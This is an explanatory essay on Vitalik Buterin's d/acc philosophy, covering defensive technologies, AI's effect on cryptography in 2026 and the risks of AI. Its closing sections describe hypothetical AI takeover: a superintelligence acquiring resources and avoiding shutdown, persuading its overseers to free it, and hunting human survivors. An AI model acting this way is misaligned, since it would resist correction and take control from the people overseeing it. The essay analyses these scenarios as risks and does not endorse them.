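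Only the navies have to do with defense, and they may help because a fleet is harder than an army to use against people at home, a reason Buterin does not give. A harbor also gives invaders somewhere to land. The study therefore supports his point about trade more than his point about invasion. In a later book, *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy*, Gerring, Apfield and colleagues (2022) put similar weight on the sea as a route for people, goods, capital and ideas. In a favorable review, Pickering noted that they warn against looking for single causes.

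### Scoring six technologies

Buterin does not score technologies on the four meanings, but doing so shows where the meanings conflict. The entries below are judgments, and a supporter of d/acc could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Technology | Defensive | Decentralized | Democratic | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ-killing ultraviolet light | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Missile defense | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
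| Central service that blocks website attacks | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Open-weight AI model | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Zero-knowledge passport proof | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| pol.is, an opinion-mapping tool | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Ultraviolet light creates the fewest conflicts between the meanings of "d". Lamps that kill airborne germs protect everyone in a room, any building can have its own, and an attacker would gain very little from them. The difficulty is consent, because a worker who can take off a mask cannot opt out of lamps that an employer has installed. Cleaner air could replace harsher measures such as lockdowns, but someone still has to decide on behalf of everyone who shares the air, and d/acc has no rule for who decides.

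Missile defense protects people from attack, but a country with a good enough shield could strike others without fearing retaliation. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems in 1972. The shield also has to be centrally run by a government, even if voters can replace that government. Buterin lists missile defense among defensive technologies, but he is wary of military work in general. He warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that someone may take up such work because of the war in Ukraine and then see a completely different war in Gaza a year later. His rule is not to rely on one country remaining both good and dominant. That rule is sensible, but it isn't a reason for a city under missile attack to refuse a shield.

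Attackers can knock a website offline by flooding it with requests, so many site owners hire a large company to filter the traffic. The filtering works, but it lets the company decide which visitors look legitimate. Buterin complains that websites make him solve puzzles when he uses a VPN, and that people in much of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia face the same suspicion because of where they live. He would let visitors prove cryptographically that they are real people. d/acc's long-term answer is clearly to build a replacement without a gatekeeper, but it offers nothing to a small newspaper that is under attack now and must either hire the company or go offline.

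With an open-weight model, the conflict is reversed. People can run the model on their own computers with their private data, and no company can take it away, but nobody can recall it from a criminal either. Buterin argued in the interview that this may favor defense in software. If everyone had a perfect bug-finding program, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers would have nothing left to exploit. Wiblin replied that the same reasoning may fail for biological weapons, because the human body is harder to patch.

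As a partial rule, Buterin proposes that regulators exempt open-weight models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. This preserves most of the benefits of openness, since few people could run a larger model at home. But he expects that laptops will eventually be able to run superintelligence, so the rule can only be temporary. People were still arguing about open-weight models in 2026.

The passport proof lets someone show that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are. A website can use it to keep out fake accounts, and a community can use it for anonymous votes. It scores well, but it depends on governments, which can issue false passports or refuse to issue real ones. People can also sell their identities. Buterin imagined someone going to a village and paying people $35 each for theirs. He suggests accepting several kinds of proof, including proof that the user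 owns some cryptocurrency. That would reduce the dependence on governments but favor people with money.

The last technology, pol.is, is a website for large discussions. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. It then highlights statements that win support from groups that otherwise disagree. Taiwan used it in 2015 to debate how to regulate Uber.

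Buterin was referring to tools of this sort when he admitted to "shoehorning". He explained that defense means protecting well-meaning people from bad actors or from nature, whereas pol.is helps well-meaning people reach agreement. In 2025 he added an axis from "survive" to "thrive" to his map of technologies, and treated pol.is as a tool for fairly cooperative settings, unlike tools built to withstand manipulation. This describes pol.is better, but it also confirms that some of what Buterin wants to accelerate is not defensive.

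### Is there a rule for settling conflicts?

Buterin does not rank the four meanings. If a technology had to fit all four, only the ultraviolet lamps and the passport proof would have a good claim to the label, though each with a reservation, and pol.is would not qualify. If fitting one were enough, nearly everything would qualify, including an open-source hacking tool.

Buterin's own practice is somewhere in between. When a protective technology concentrates power, he looks for another design that protects people without concentrating it, such as the proof that could replace website gatekeepers. This habit is more useful to inventors, who can choose what to build next, than to a mayor or a hospital manager, who has to choose from what already exists. Buterin calls centralized control "a spectrum", so he presumably accepts some trade-offs, but he has not said how much safety he would give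 up for how much decentralization.

Buterin answers the complaint that such categories are vague by comparing them to "freedom", which is also vague at the edges. People can argue that high taxes reduce freedom by taking money from those who earned it, or that the welfare they fund increases freedom by relieving people of worry, but few would conclude that the concept is meaningless. Similarly, he sees clear cases among technologies. Nuclear weapons favor attack, while nuclear power helps people flourish and is neutral between attack and defense. He accepts that a technology may play different roles at different times, and regards the unclear cases as a chance to understand the principle better. The d/acc research group, which works under the name "critical d/acc", also takes this view and expects the idea to become stronger as people question its categories.

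The comparison with freedom is a fair defense of the idea, because most useful political words have unclear boundaries. But d/acc is also a guide to where people should put their money and effort, and vagueness is a problem in a guide, as Buterin himself described in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people may change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and otherwise find new ways to describe what they were already doing. He could see AI companies doing the same by calling their products defensive.

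He thought any ideology faces this problem, and that good ideas need "teeth", in the hands of people who care more about the goals than about profit. But he did not say who those people should be, and a central body that decided what counts as d/acc would violate d/acc's principle of decentralization.

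## Which technologies does d/acc want to speed up?

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into categories in his 2023 essay, though there is no official list of d/acc technologies. He first separates the physical world (atoms) from the digital world (bits). He divides the physical world by size, with missiles and power cuts at the large end and viruses at the small end. Size means little for software, so he divides the digital world by how easily people can agree, in principle, on who the attacker is. Everyone can see who is in the wrong when someone empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, but people often can't agree on who is deceiving whom when someone posts a disputed claim about a war.

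| Domain | Typical threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical defense | War, disaster, failed supply chains | Local power and food, satellite internet, self-sufficient settlements |
| Biological defense | Natural and engineered diseases | Cleaner indoor air, early detection, fast open-source vaccines |
| Cyber defense | Hacking, theft, spam | Secure phone chips, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs |
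| Info defense | Scams, misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets, wallets that warn of fraud |

### Large physical defense: shorter supply chains

Buterin thinks resilient everyday infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields, which may come to mind first. He wants tools that let people survive, and even live comfortably, without long international supply chains.

Long chains are fragile because every link has to hold. Suppose a town gets water only if ten things keep working, such as the power station, the pumps and the deliveries of treatment chemicals. If each has a 95 percent chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that all ten survive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Making one of them indestructible raises that only to 63 percent. Adding a local well with a solar pump helps much more, even if it has only an 80 percent chance of working. The town then goes without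 water only if both systems fail. The chance of that is 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 percent, so the town's chance of having water rises to 92 percent.

The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is doubtful in the disaster Buterin mentions. He writes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from supply chain disruptions rather than the initial blast and radiation, but he gives no figures. In a 2022 study in Nature Food, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly and that more than five billion could starve within about two years. Most of the deaths would come later, as Buterin says, but the main cause in their model is soot from burning cities, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Supply chains also matter, because the estimate assumes that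 countries stop trading food.

Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this. But if Xia and colleagues are roughly right, a vegetable garden and a solar panel would be poor protection, because both need sunlight. Stored grain would help more. Local supplies make more sense against smaller disasters, such as an attack on the power grid or a blockade of a port.

Buterin's example for internet access is Starlink, a satellite network that had helped keep Ukraine online for a year and a half when he wrote. A user's dish exchanges signals with satellites overhead, so it doesn't need the local cables and towers that an invader can destroy. It still needs electricity and the permission of the company that runs the network. In 2022 Elon Musk, who controls that company, personally refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.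 The request also shows that a network that keeps hospitals online can guide an attack, so Buterin's claim that tools for self-sufficient living carry a low risk of offensive use fits a satellite network less well than it fits a well for drinking water.

He even includes the settlement of other planets in this category. A self-sufficient colony could survive a catastrophe on Earth, and if nobody builds one, the methods engineers develop for it may still make communities here more resilient.

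### Biological defense: cleaner air

Buterin gives several reasons to expect more pandemics. More people live in crowded cities, and more people fly. Factory farms breed new strains of influenza. Measles probably evolved from a cattle virus less than 3,000 years ago, so diseases that cross over from farm animals can stay with us for a long time. Biotechnology adds the risk of deliberate plagues. In 2023 someone could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. The person who released the resulting virus might never be identified.

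He hopes that protection could be widely available within a month of a pandemic starting. Automatic monitoring would detect the disease, and local manufacturers would make an open-source vaccine that people could take at home as a nose spray. Meanwhile, cleaner air would slow the spread. If 100 people are infected and cases double every four days, there are about 18,000 cases after a month, compared with 800 if cleaner air stretches the doubling time to ten days.

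The Wells-Riley equation, which researchers have used since a 1978 study of measles in a school, gives a way to estimate how much cleaner air helps in one room:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that a susceptible person in the room catches the disease. I is the number of infectious people, and q is the number of "quanta" each of them breathes out per hour. A quantum is the amount of infectious material that would infect about 63 percent of a group if each person inhaled that amount. Each person breathes a volume p of air per hour and spends t hours in the room, which receives a volume Q of clean air per hour. Iqpt/Q is therefore the average number of quanta that each person inhales.

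Suppose one infectious pupil sits for six hours with 30 susceptible classmates in a classroom of 200 cubic meters. The pupil gives off 20 quanta an hour, each classmate breathes half a cubic meter of air an hour, and ventilation supplies 400 cubic meters of clean air an hour. Each classmate inhales 20 × 0.5 × 6 / 400 = 0.15 quanta, so the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 percent.

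| Clean air per hour | Risk to each classmate | Expected infections among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m³ | 13.9% | 4.2 |
| 1,200 m³ | 4.9% | 1.5 |
| 2,000 m³ | 3.0% | 0.9 |

The first 800 cubic meters of extra clean air prevent far more infections than the next 800, but the second addition brings the expected number of infections below one. If all infections happened in rooms like this, with one such day per infectious person, each case would lead to fewer than one new case on average and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin similarly writes that much better air would keep many pandemics from starting.

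Either filters or open windows can supply the clean air, because the equation depends only on how much air is free of live germs. Ultraviolet lamps have the same effect by killing germs in the room's air. Balvi, the fund that Buterin financed with his Shiba Inu windfall, has supported research on such lamps, along with air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States.

Real conditions are less favorable than the example. The equation assumes that the air is evenly mixed, but a pupil sitting next to an infected person inhales more virus than one by the door. Some people also give off much more virus than others. At 200 quanta an hour, raising the clean air from 400 to 2,000 cubic meters cuts the expected number of infections from 23 to 8, which is still a large outbreak. People also infect each other at home and in bars, and clean air does not prevent diseases that spread through water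 or sex. It appeals to d/acc supporters because it works before anyone has identified the germ, so it could slow an engineered virus for which no vaccine exists yet.

### Cyber defense: a passport without a name

Buterin admits that computer security is poor, but he thinks people overlook how much it has improved. Many phones have a separate secure chip that can protect secrets even after someone hacks the rest of the phone. Browsers keep web apps away from most of the files on a computer. His boldest evidence is that most cryptocurrency had gone unstolen for over a decade, even though anyone who could hack into enough wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars.

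He is most enthusiastic about cryptographic proofs, and his example is proof of citizenship. Modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the country that issued it. A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a matching public key. A phone can read the chip, and a website could check the signature, but the website would then see the holder's name, birth date and passport number.

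A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The usual explanation uses two balls that differ only in color and a friend who is color-blind. You want to convince the friend that the colors differ without revealing which ball is red. The friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. You will always be right if you can see the colors, but only half the time if you are bluffing, so a bluffer's chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After enough rounds, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

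For the passport, Buterin suggests a ZK-SNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. A typical design works roughly like this:

1. The app expresses the claim "I hold details that this country has signed, and they list me as its citizen" as a long list of equations.
2. The phone solves the equations with the real passport data and encodes the solution in polynomials, which are sums of powers of x such as 3x² + 5x + 1. It then publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, like a sealed envelope, so it can't change them later.
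3. The phone proves that the polynomials fit together correctly at a randomly chosen point, and adds random numbers to hide the data.
4. The website checks this with the country's public key and learns only whether the claim is true.

Checking one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false solution has practically no chance of passing.

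A website may also want to stop one person from opening many accounts. To make this possible, the phone scrambles a secret from the passport together with the website's name to produce a code. The same passport always gives the same code on one site, which can then refuse a second account, but it gives a different code on every other site, so two sites can't use the codes to match their users. If the code depends only on what is in the passport, the government that issued it may be able to recompute the code from its own records and work out who is behind an account. Designers can prevent this by mixing in a secret that only the user knows, but then they need another way to stop people from registering again with a new secret.

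### Info defense: notes that both sides accept

Buterin describes info defense as more collective than cyber defense because checking a cryptographic signature can't settle a political argument, so info defense has to draw on the judgment of many people. He likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds give a running estimate of what will happen. He concedes that few people bet on anything but the biggest events, and suggests that AIs could bet on the smaller ones.

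He is also a "huge fan" of Community Notes, a feature of Twitter, now X, that lets volunteers attach corrections or context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply published the most popular notes, the larger political camp would always win. X publishes the method it uses instead. At its core is a formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

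predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is higher for users who tend to like every note. The number fᵤ represents the user's viewpoint, and fₙ the note's slant. When they have the same sign, the user is likely to approve of the note because it suits their side. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the approval that the user's generosity and viewpoint don't explain. In the basic version of the system, X shows a note as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40.

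The software finds all these numbers by choosing the values that best predict the ratings people gave, with a penalty for large values. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, iᵤ and iₙ than on the viewpoint terms, so the software attributes approval to shared viewpoint where the ratings reasonably allow it.

Suppose two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, the baseline is 0.2, no user is unusually generous, and we ignore the penalty. A hundred people rate each of two notes:

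| | First camp | Second camp | Total approval | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 80 of 80 approve | 0 of 20 approve | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shared note | 35 of 50 approve | 35 of 50 approve | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |

For the one-sided note, the prediction has to be 1 in the first camp and 0 in the second. The only solution is iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For the shared note, the average is 0.7 in both camps, so the slant is zero and iₙ is 0.5. X would publish the shared note and hold back the one-sided note, even though more people liked the one-sided note.

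This makes it hard for one camp to take over the system by recruiting more members. But a true note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, and a mistake that both sides share can get through. Agreement also takes time, and a false post may do most of its damage in the first few hours. Buterin would like a similar tool in web browsers, covering the whole internet. It would be useful on a page selling fake medicine, but would often have nothing to show on the most bitterly disputed subjects, where people probably need help most.

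### AI makes software easier to verify

The cyber part of the map has changed the most since 2023, because of AI. One change is in formal verification, which Buterin did not list in the original essay. Programmers normally test software by running it on some inputs and hoping it works the same way on the rest. Even a tiny program can have too many inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property for every permitted input, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

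Experts have used mathematical proofs to verify software for decades, but slowly. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write many of these proofs, so verification takes much less human labor.

AI-written proofs about code are close to ideal for d/acc. Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because anyone can run the proof checker. A single proof can protect everyone who uses the same code, and it is of little use to an attacker. But the work of proving code correct also turns up bugs, and an attacker could run the same kind of search and keep the bugs secret.

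The guarantees are also narrow, because a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. A proof that a program never makes a memory error rules out an important class of attack, but the program could still send someone's password to the wrong person.

### AI puts pressure on cryptography

Cryptography favors defenders because a phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, while breaking the encryption should take more computing power than anyone has. Cryptographers measure this margin in bits. If a system has 128-bit security, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. But nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, so a better method of attack can shrink the margin suddenly. A loss of 20 bits reduces the number of steps by a factor of about a million.

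On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The same day, the NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems that should resist future quantum computers. It also told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to Matishak and Martin in *Feds* (2026). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the push for faster upgrades. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto,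 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

People then tried to guess what the companies had found. Some confused it with research that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian separates the two in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Outside cryptographers had judged the published work interesting but no threat to anything in use, whereas the worrying discoveries remained secret. Soghoian also collects hints from better-informed people. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, advised people to assume that the discoveries affect RSA and elliptic curves, the two main foundations of encryption on the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable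 source that someone had broken a widely used elliptic curve, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts on December 3 who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised companies to move quickly. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers using unreleased models had found weaknesses in some internet security systems. The companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and aimed to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027 (Halvorsen, in *Buterin*, 2026).

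The news soon affected Buterin's own field. On December 6 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain's development, warned people to treat an elliptic curve called BN254 as insecure. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between a payment's sender and receiver, relies on this curve. The Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money over the following weeks. It said today's computers could attack the system but that the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

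Buterin was more cautious about the blockchain. Ethereum's validators, the computers that run the network, sign blocks of transactions with a stronger curve, BLS12-381. He described this curve as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe", though Halvorsen notes that he was relying on unverified rumors. He said Ethereum's developers had shifted their plans toward cryptography based on hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints. Hash functions have much less mathematical structure for attackers to exploit, but signatures based on them take up more space.

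Semaphore, the software behind anonymous voting in Zupass, uses the same BN254 curve as Tornado Cash. Someone who broke the curve could forge this kind of proof and pose as a member or citizen, but couldn't unmask the people behind earlier proofs, because the random numbers that hide the data don't depend on the curve. Developers can prevent these forgeries by switching to another proof system. That wouldn't be enough for passport proofs, because countries also sign the passports themselves with RSA or elliptic curves. If an attacker could forge those signatures, a better proof would only confirm that a false passport carried a valid signature. Governments would have to issue new passports, and many of the old ones would remain valid for up to ten years.

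Buterin expects AI to do only limited damage to cryptography. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (December 7), he said in remarks about lattice-based systems that AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, although some might need longer keys, which would make them slower. He has also described a severe event of this kind as a one-time disruption that leads to tougher protection. That is plausible for signatures, because users can switch to a stronger system before anyone forges them. It is less reassuring for secrets, because a spy agency that recorded encrypted messages in 2020 can read them whenever a method becomes available, even if the encryption has since been upgraded.

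Formal verification can't fill this gap either. A proof can show that a program carries out an encryption method exactly as designed, but the program will still be insecure if the method is weak.

The secrecy is also awkward for d/acc because it leaves most people dependent on a small group, which Buterin hoped cryptography would prevent. A few companies and the US government know what is wrong, while Ethereum's developers, who have to protect a public network, were working from rumors. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet. They have a good reason, since publishing an attack before people can upgrade would help thieves.

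### Where the map strains

Some technologies are hard to classify because they belong in two categories. Starlink consists of physical equipment, but it carries information. EPIWATCH, which Balvi has funded, is a biological defense, but it is also software that searches public data for early signs of epidemics and has to sort true reports from false ones. Buterin calls wallets that warn people about scams an "intermediate case". He thinks a scam is harder to define than a hack but easier to define than misinformation.

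Cyber defense can overlap with protecting people from deception, as the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows. Hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The staff signed what looked like a routine transaction, and the hackers took about $1.5 billion. The cryptography worked perfectly, but the hack succeeded by deceiving people, and a wallet that clearly explained what they were signing might have stopped it.

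Buterin's test for dividing bits also combines two questions. People may disagree about whether something is an attack, or they may agree that it is one but not know who did it, as when a thief hides behind a chain of anonymous accounts. Buterin is mainly interested in whether people agree that a type of act is wrong, but whether the culprit can be traced often determines which defense is practical. The threat of punishment may deter attackers if investigators can identify them; otherwise, people need protection that works against anyone. Buterin points out that artificial plagues are attacks of this untraceable kind, but he classifies them only by size.

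Even in cyber defense, people can disagree about what counts as an attack. Buterin treats it as obvious that someone who floods a website with requests is malicious. But a program that visits thousands of pages for a customer comparing prices may look much the same to the site's owner, who may consider it an attack even though the customer sees it as ordinary shopping. As more people use AI agents to browse for them, part of cyber defense will come to involve the kind of disputes that Buterin assigned to info defense.

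Tools that serve attackers are a bigger problem. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash, for example, to launder stolen money, and the US Treasury sanctioned it from 2022 to 2025. Buterin said in 2022 that he had used it too, to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients. He hopes redesigned payment systems will shut out known criminals, but even these need someone to keep a list of thefts, and people will sometimes disagree about what belongs on it.

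Bug-finding AI also helps both attackers and defenders, and it favors defense only if developers use it before criminals do. The map does not account for timing, nor does it help people choose between, say, a million air filters and a better proof checker. The axis Buterin added in 2025 does not rank projects either. For someone deciding what to build, the original map is most useful as a list of places to look, but they would still need to ask who else could use the result and how soon.

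## Why does d/acc treat AI as an exception to its optimism?

Buterin is optimistic about technology largely because of its record. The printing press, the telephone, contraception and the airplane all upset people who depended on the old order, and he thinks that on balance the pessimists were wrong every time. He puts AI in a different and much smaller category, with the origin of life, the appearance of multicellular organisms and the rise of humans above monkeys, while people who dismiss its dangers usually group it with the earlier inventions. Events in this smaller category determined what would dominate the planet, and none has ever displaced humans.

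### How AI could end humanity

Buterin's argument for unusual care has seven steps:

1. AI is becoming a new kind of mind, not just another tool, and it may well overtake human intelligence.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI can usually achieve more with more resources, and it can achieve nothing once someone has shut it down. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate aims, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence.
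3. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are the ones who might shut an AI down. A superintelligence could therefore benefit from getting rid of us.
4. Nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of protecting people in a way that holds up in situations its designers did not foresee.
5. A superintelligence might therefore turn against humanity, and if it did, it might kill everyone.
6. Other disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, but extinction does not.
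7. People should therefore be more careful with superintelligence than with other technologies, even though delay is costly.

Suppose a company tells a superintelligent AI to cure as many diseases as possible. It will find more cures if it has more computers, electricity and laboratories, and none after someone switches it off. The AI would therefore have a reason to acquire those resources and avoid being switched off, even if it didn't hate people or enjoy power. The same would be true if its goal were to make money or prove theorems.

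Instrumental convergence explains why power is useful for many goals, but it doesn't imply that every AI will seek power regardless of the consequences. An AI with a limited task would gain little from taking over the world, and one that gave enough weight to its instructions would let people switch it off. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth step, that developers can't reliably build such an AI.

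The sixth step separates AI from the other dangers d/acc addresses. Buterin expects that even a nuclear war or an engineered plague would leave "islands of civilization" from which people could recover. A hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors, and he warns that even Mars may not be safe. The self-sufficient colony he recommends as protection against other catastrophes may therefore be useless against this one.

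Buterin calls the whole argument speculative and advises people to be wary of stories with many steps, which can be less likely than they sound. If an argument has five uncertain steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, though the total risk could be higher because AI might also cause extinction in some other way. The 8 percent figure happens to be close to Buterin's own estimate. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview, he put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 percent a year earlier, mainly because AI progress had seemed slower than people expected. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so that reason is now weak.

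Wiblin, the interviewer, had a similar estimate and called it "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". The benefits of AI would easily outweigh a risk of one in 10,000, while carrying on would be crazy if the risk were one in two. At around 10 percent, whether to carry on depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 30 million / 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

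### What researchers think the odds are

Buterin supported his concern with a 2022 survey in which, he wrote, machine learning researchers gave on average a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will literally kill us all. He compared this with a person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes. His summary slightly overstated the result. The question covered both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some researchers may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but lose control.

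| Survey | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5%, or 10% when the question specified loss of control over AI |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The research group behind the 2022 survey repeated it in 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered the question in the table gave a mean of 16.2 percent, far above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome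 as bad as extinction. About two-thirds of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of something extremely bad.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. It put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including a great deal about this debate.

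The latest large expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers a somewhat different danger, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Civilization could recover from many such catastrophes, so the forecasters' estimates are not estimates of extinction risk. But they depend strongly on the first step of Buterin's argument. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert thought the catastrophe five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

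Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand. That figure is presumably high in part because worried people were more likely to attend. AI researchers are a better group to ask, but they have no record of predicting extinctions either. Their answers are good evidence that the worry is common in the field, but weak evidence about the true probability.

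### Living as pets

Buterin has two further worries that would remain even if AI never attacked anyone. The first came from asking people which depiction of a future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, a civilization in Iain Banks's novels where superintelligent machines called Minds take care of everyone. People there could live indefinitely in good health, but most choose to die after about 400 years.

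Buterin is not satisfied with this, because the Minds are completely in charge and even the human heroes mostly run errands for them. He quotes the writer Gavin Leech, who says that a climber in the Culture can make a cliff dangerous only by telling a Mind not to catch them. Buterin concludes that humans would struggle to be anything but pets in a world run by friendly superintelligence.

*Star Trek* has an alternative, in which humans command ships with very capable computers. Buterin thinks this could not last, even if the computers started out obedient. A captain who insisted on making every decision would lose to a rival who let the computer decide, because the computer thinks better and knows more. The computer might also persuade people to free it. Buterin asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most could persuade the child to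 sign a paper releasing them.

Nielsen finds this plausible but too sweeping. Computers play chess far better than people, and chess is extremely competitive, yet humans still hold the world championship and run the game. They do so because chess fans want to watch humans and the rules keep computers out. People may keep other roles for the same reason, perhaps in sports or politics. But chess gives little reason to expect this in business, where a customer waiting for a package rarely cares who planned the route, and even less reason to expect it in war.

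Nielsen also doubts that people now have as much control as the argument suggests, because large organizations and rivalries already shape much of what they do. In his view, someone who builds advanced AI because China might otherwise build it first has already given up a lot of control to something larger than any human.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked why being a pet would be so bad. He said he had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't fully understand kept him safe and let him play. Buterin replied that many people with over ten million dollars keep working when they could retire in luxury, which suggests they would rather have a harsh life as lions than a peaceful one as sheep. Wiblin objected that the news overrepresents such people and rarely covers those who enjoy a quiet family life. Buterin agreed that preferences differ and said it would be interesting to learn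 more about them.

Even someone who would enjoy life as an AI's pet has a reason to worry, which follows from d/acc's distrust of concentrated power. A pet's comfort depends on its owner's goodwill, and the pet can do nothing if that changes.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Buterin also worries about AI that does exactly what its owner wants. He begins with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot with a huge empire could not watch everyone and had to depend on local officials, who did not always obey. He admits that this let local bosses rob and oppress people, but it also gave the ruler's opponents somewhere to hide and regroup. By the twentieth century, modern transport had made distance less of an obstacle to rulers, and AI could make their limited attention less of an obstacle too.

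Buterin fears that automation would let a few hundred people, or even five, rule a whole country. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, plus a large network of informers. He notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees in 2023, or one for every 200,000, though answering customers is easier than controlling a population. In the interview, he described an early version of automated control in Russia, where the police may let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the people who took part, and knock on their doors days or months later.

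Armies restrain rulers as well, because soldiers can refuse. Buterin credits people who used their own judgment with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Rulers also have to give soldiers and citizens a reason to fight, even if it is a lie, and even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans. Buterin writes that a dictator with a robot army could invade a neighbor on a drunken impulse, within hours.

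Nielsen, who had largely missed this point about starting wars, takes it seriously. But he is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft aren't much worse, since they know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans. The usual answers are that companies have no police and that customers can leave, but he finds neither fully convincing. The companies' example suggests that being able to watch everyone does not automatically produce tyranny. Laws, rival companies and the motives of the people in charge also matter, but a government that controls the courts and the robots could remove some of those limits.

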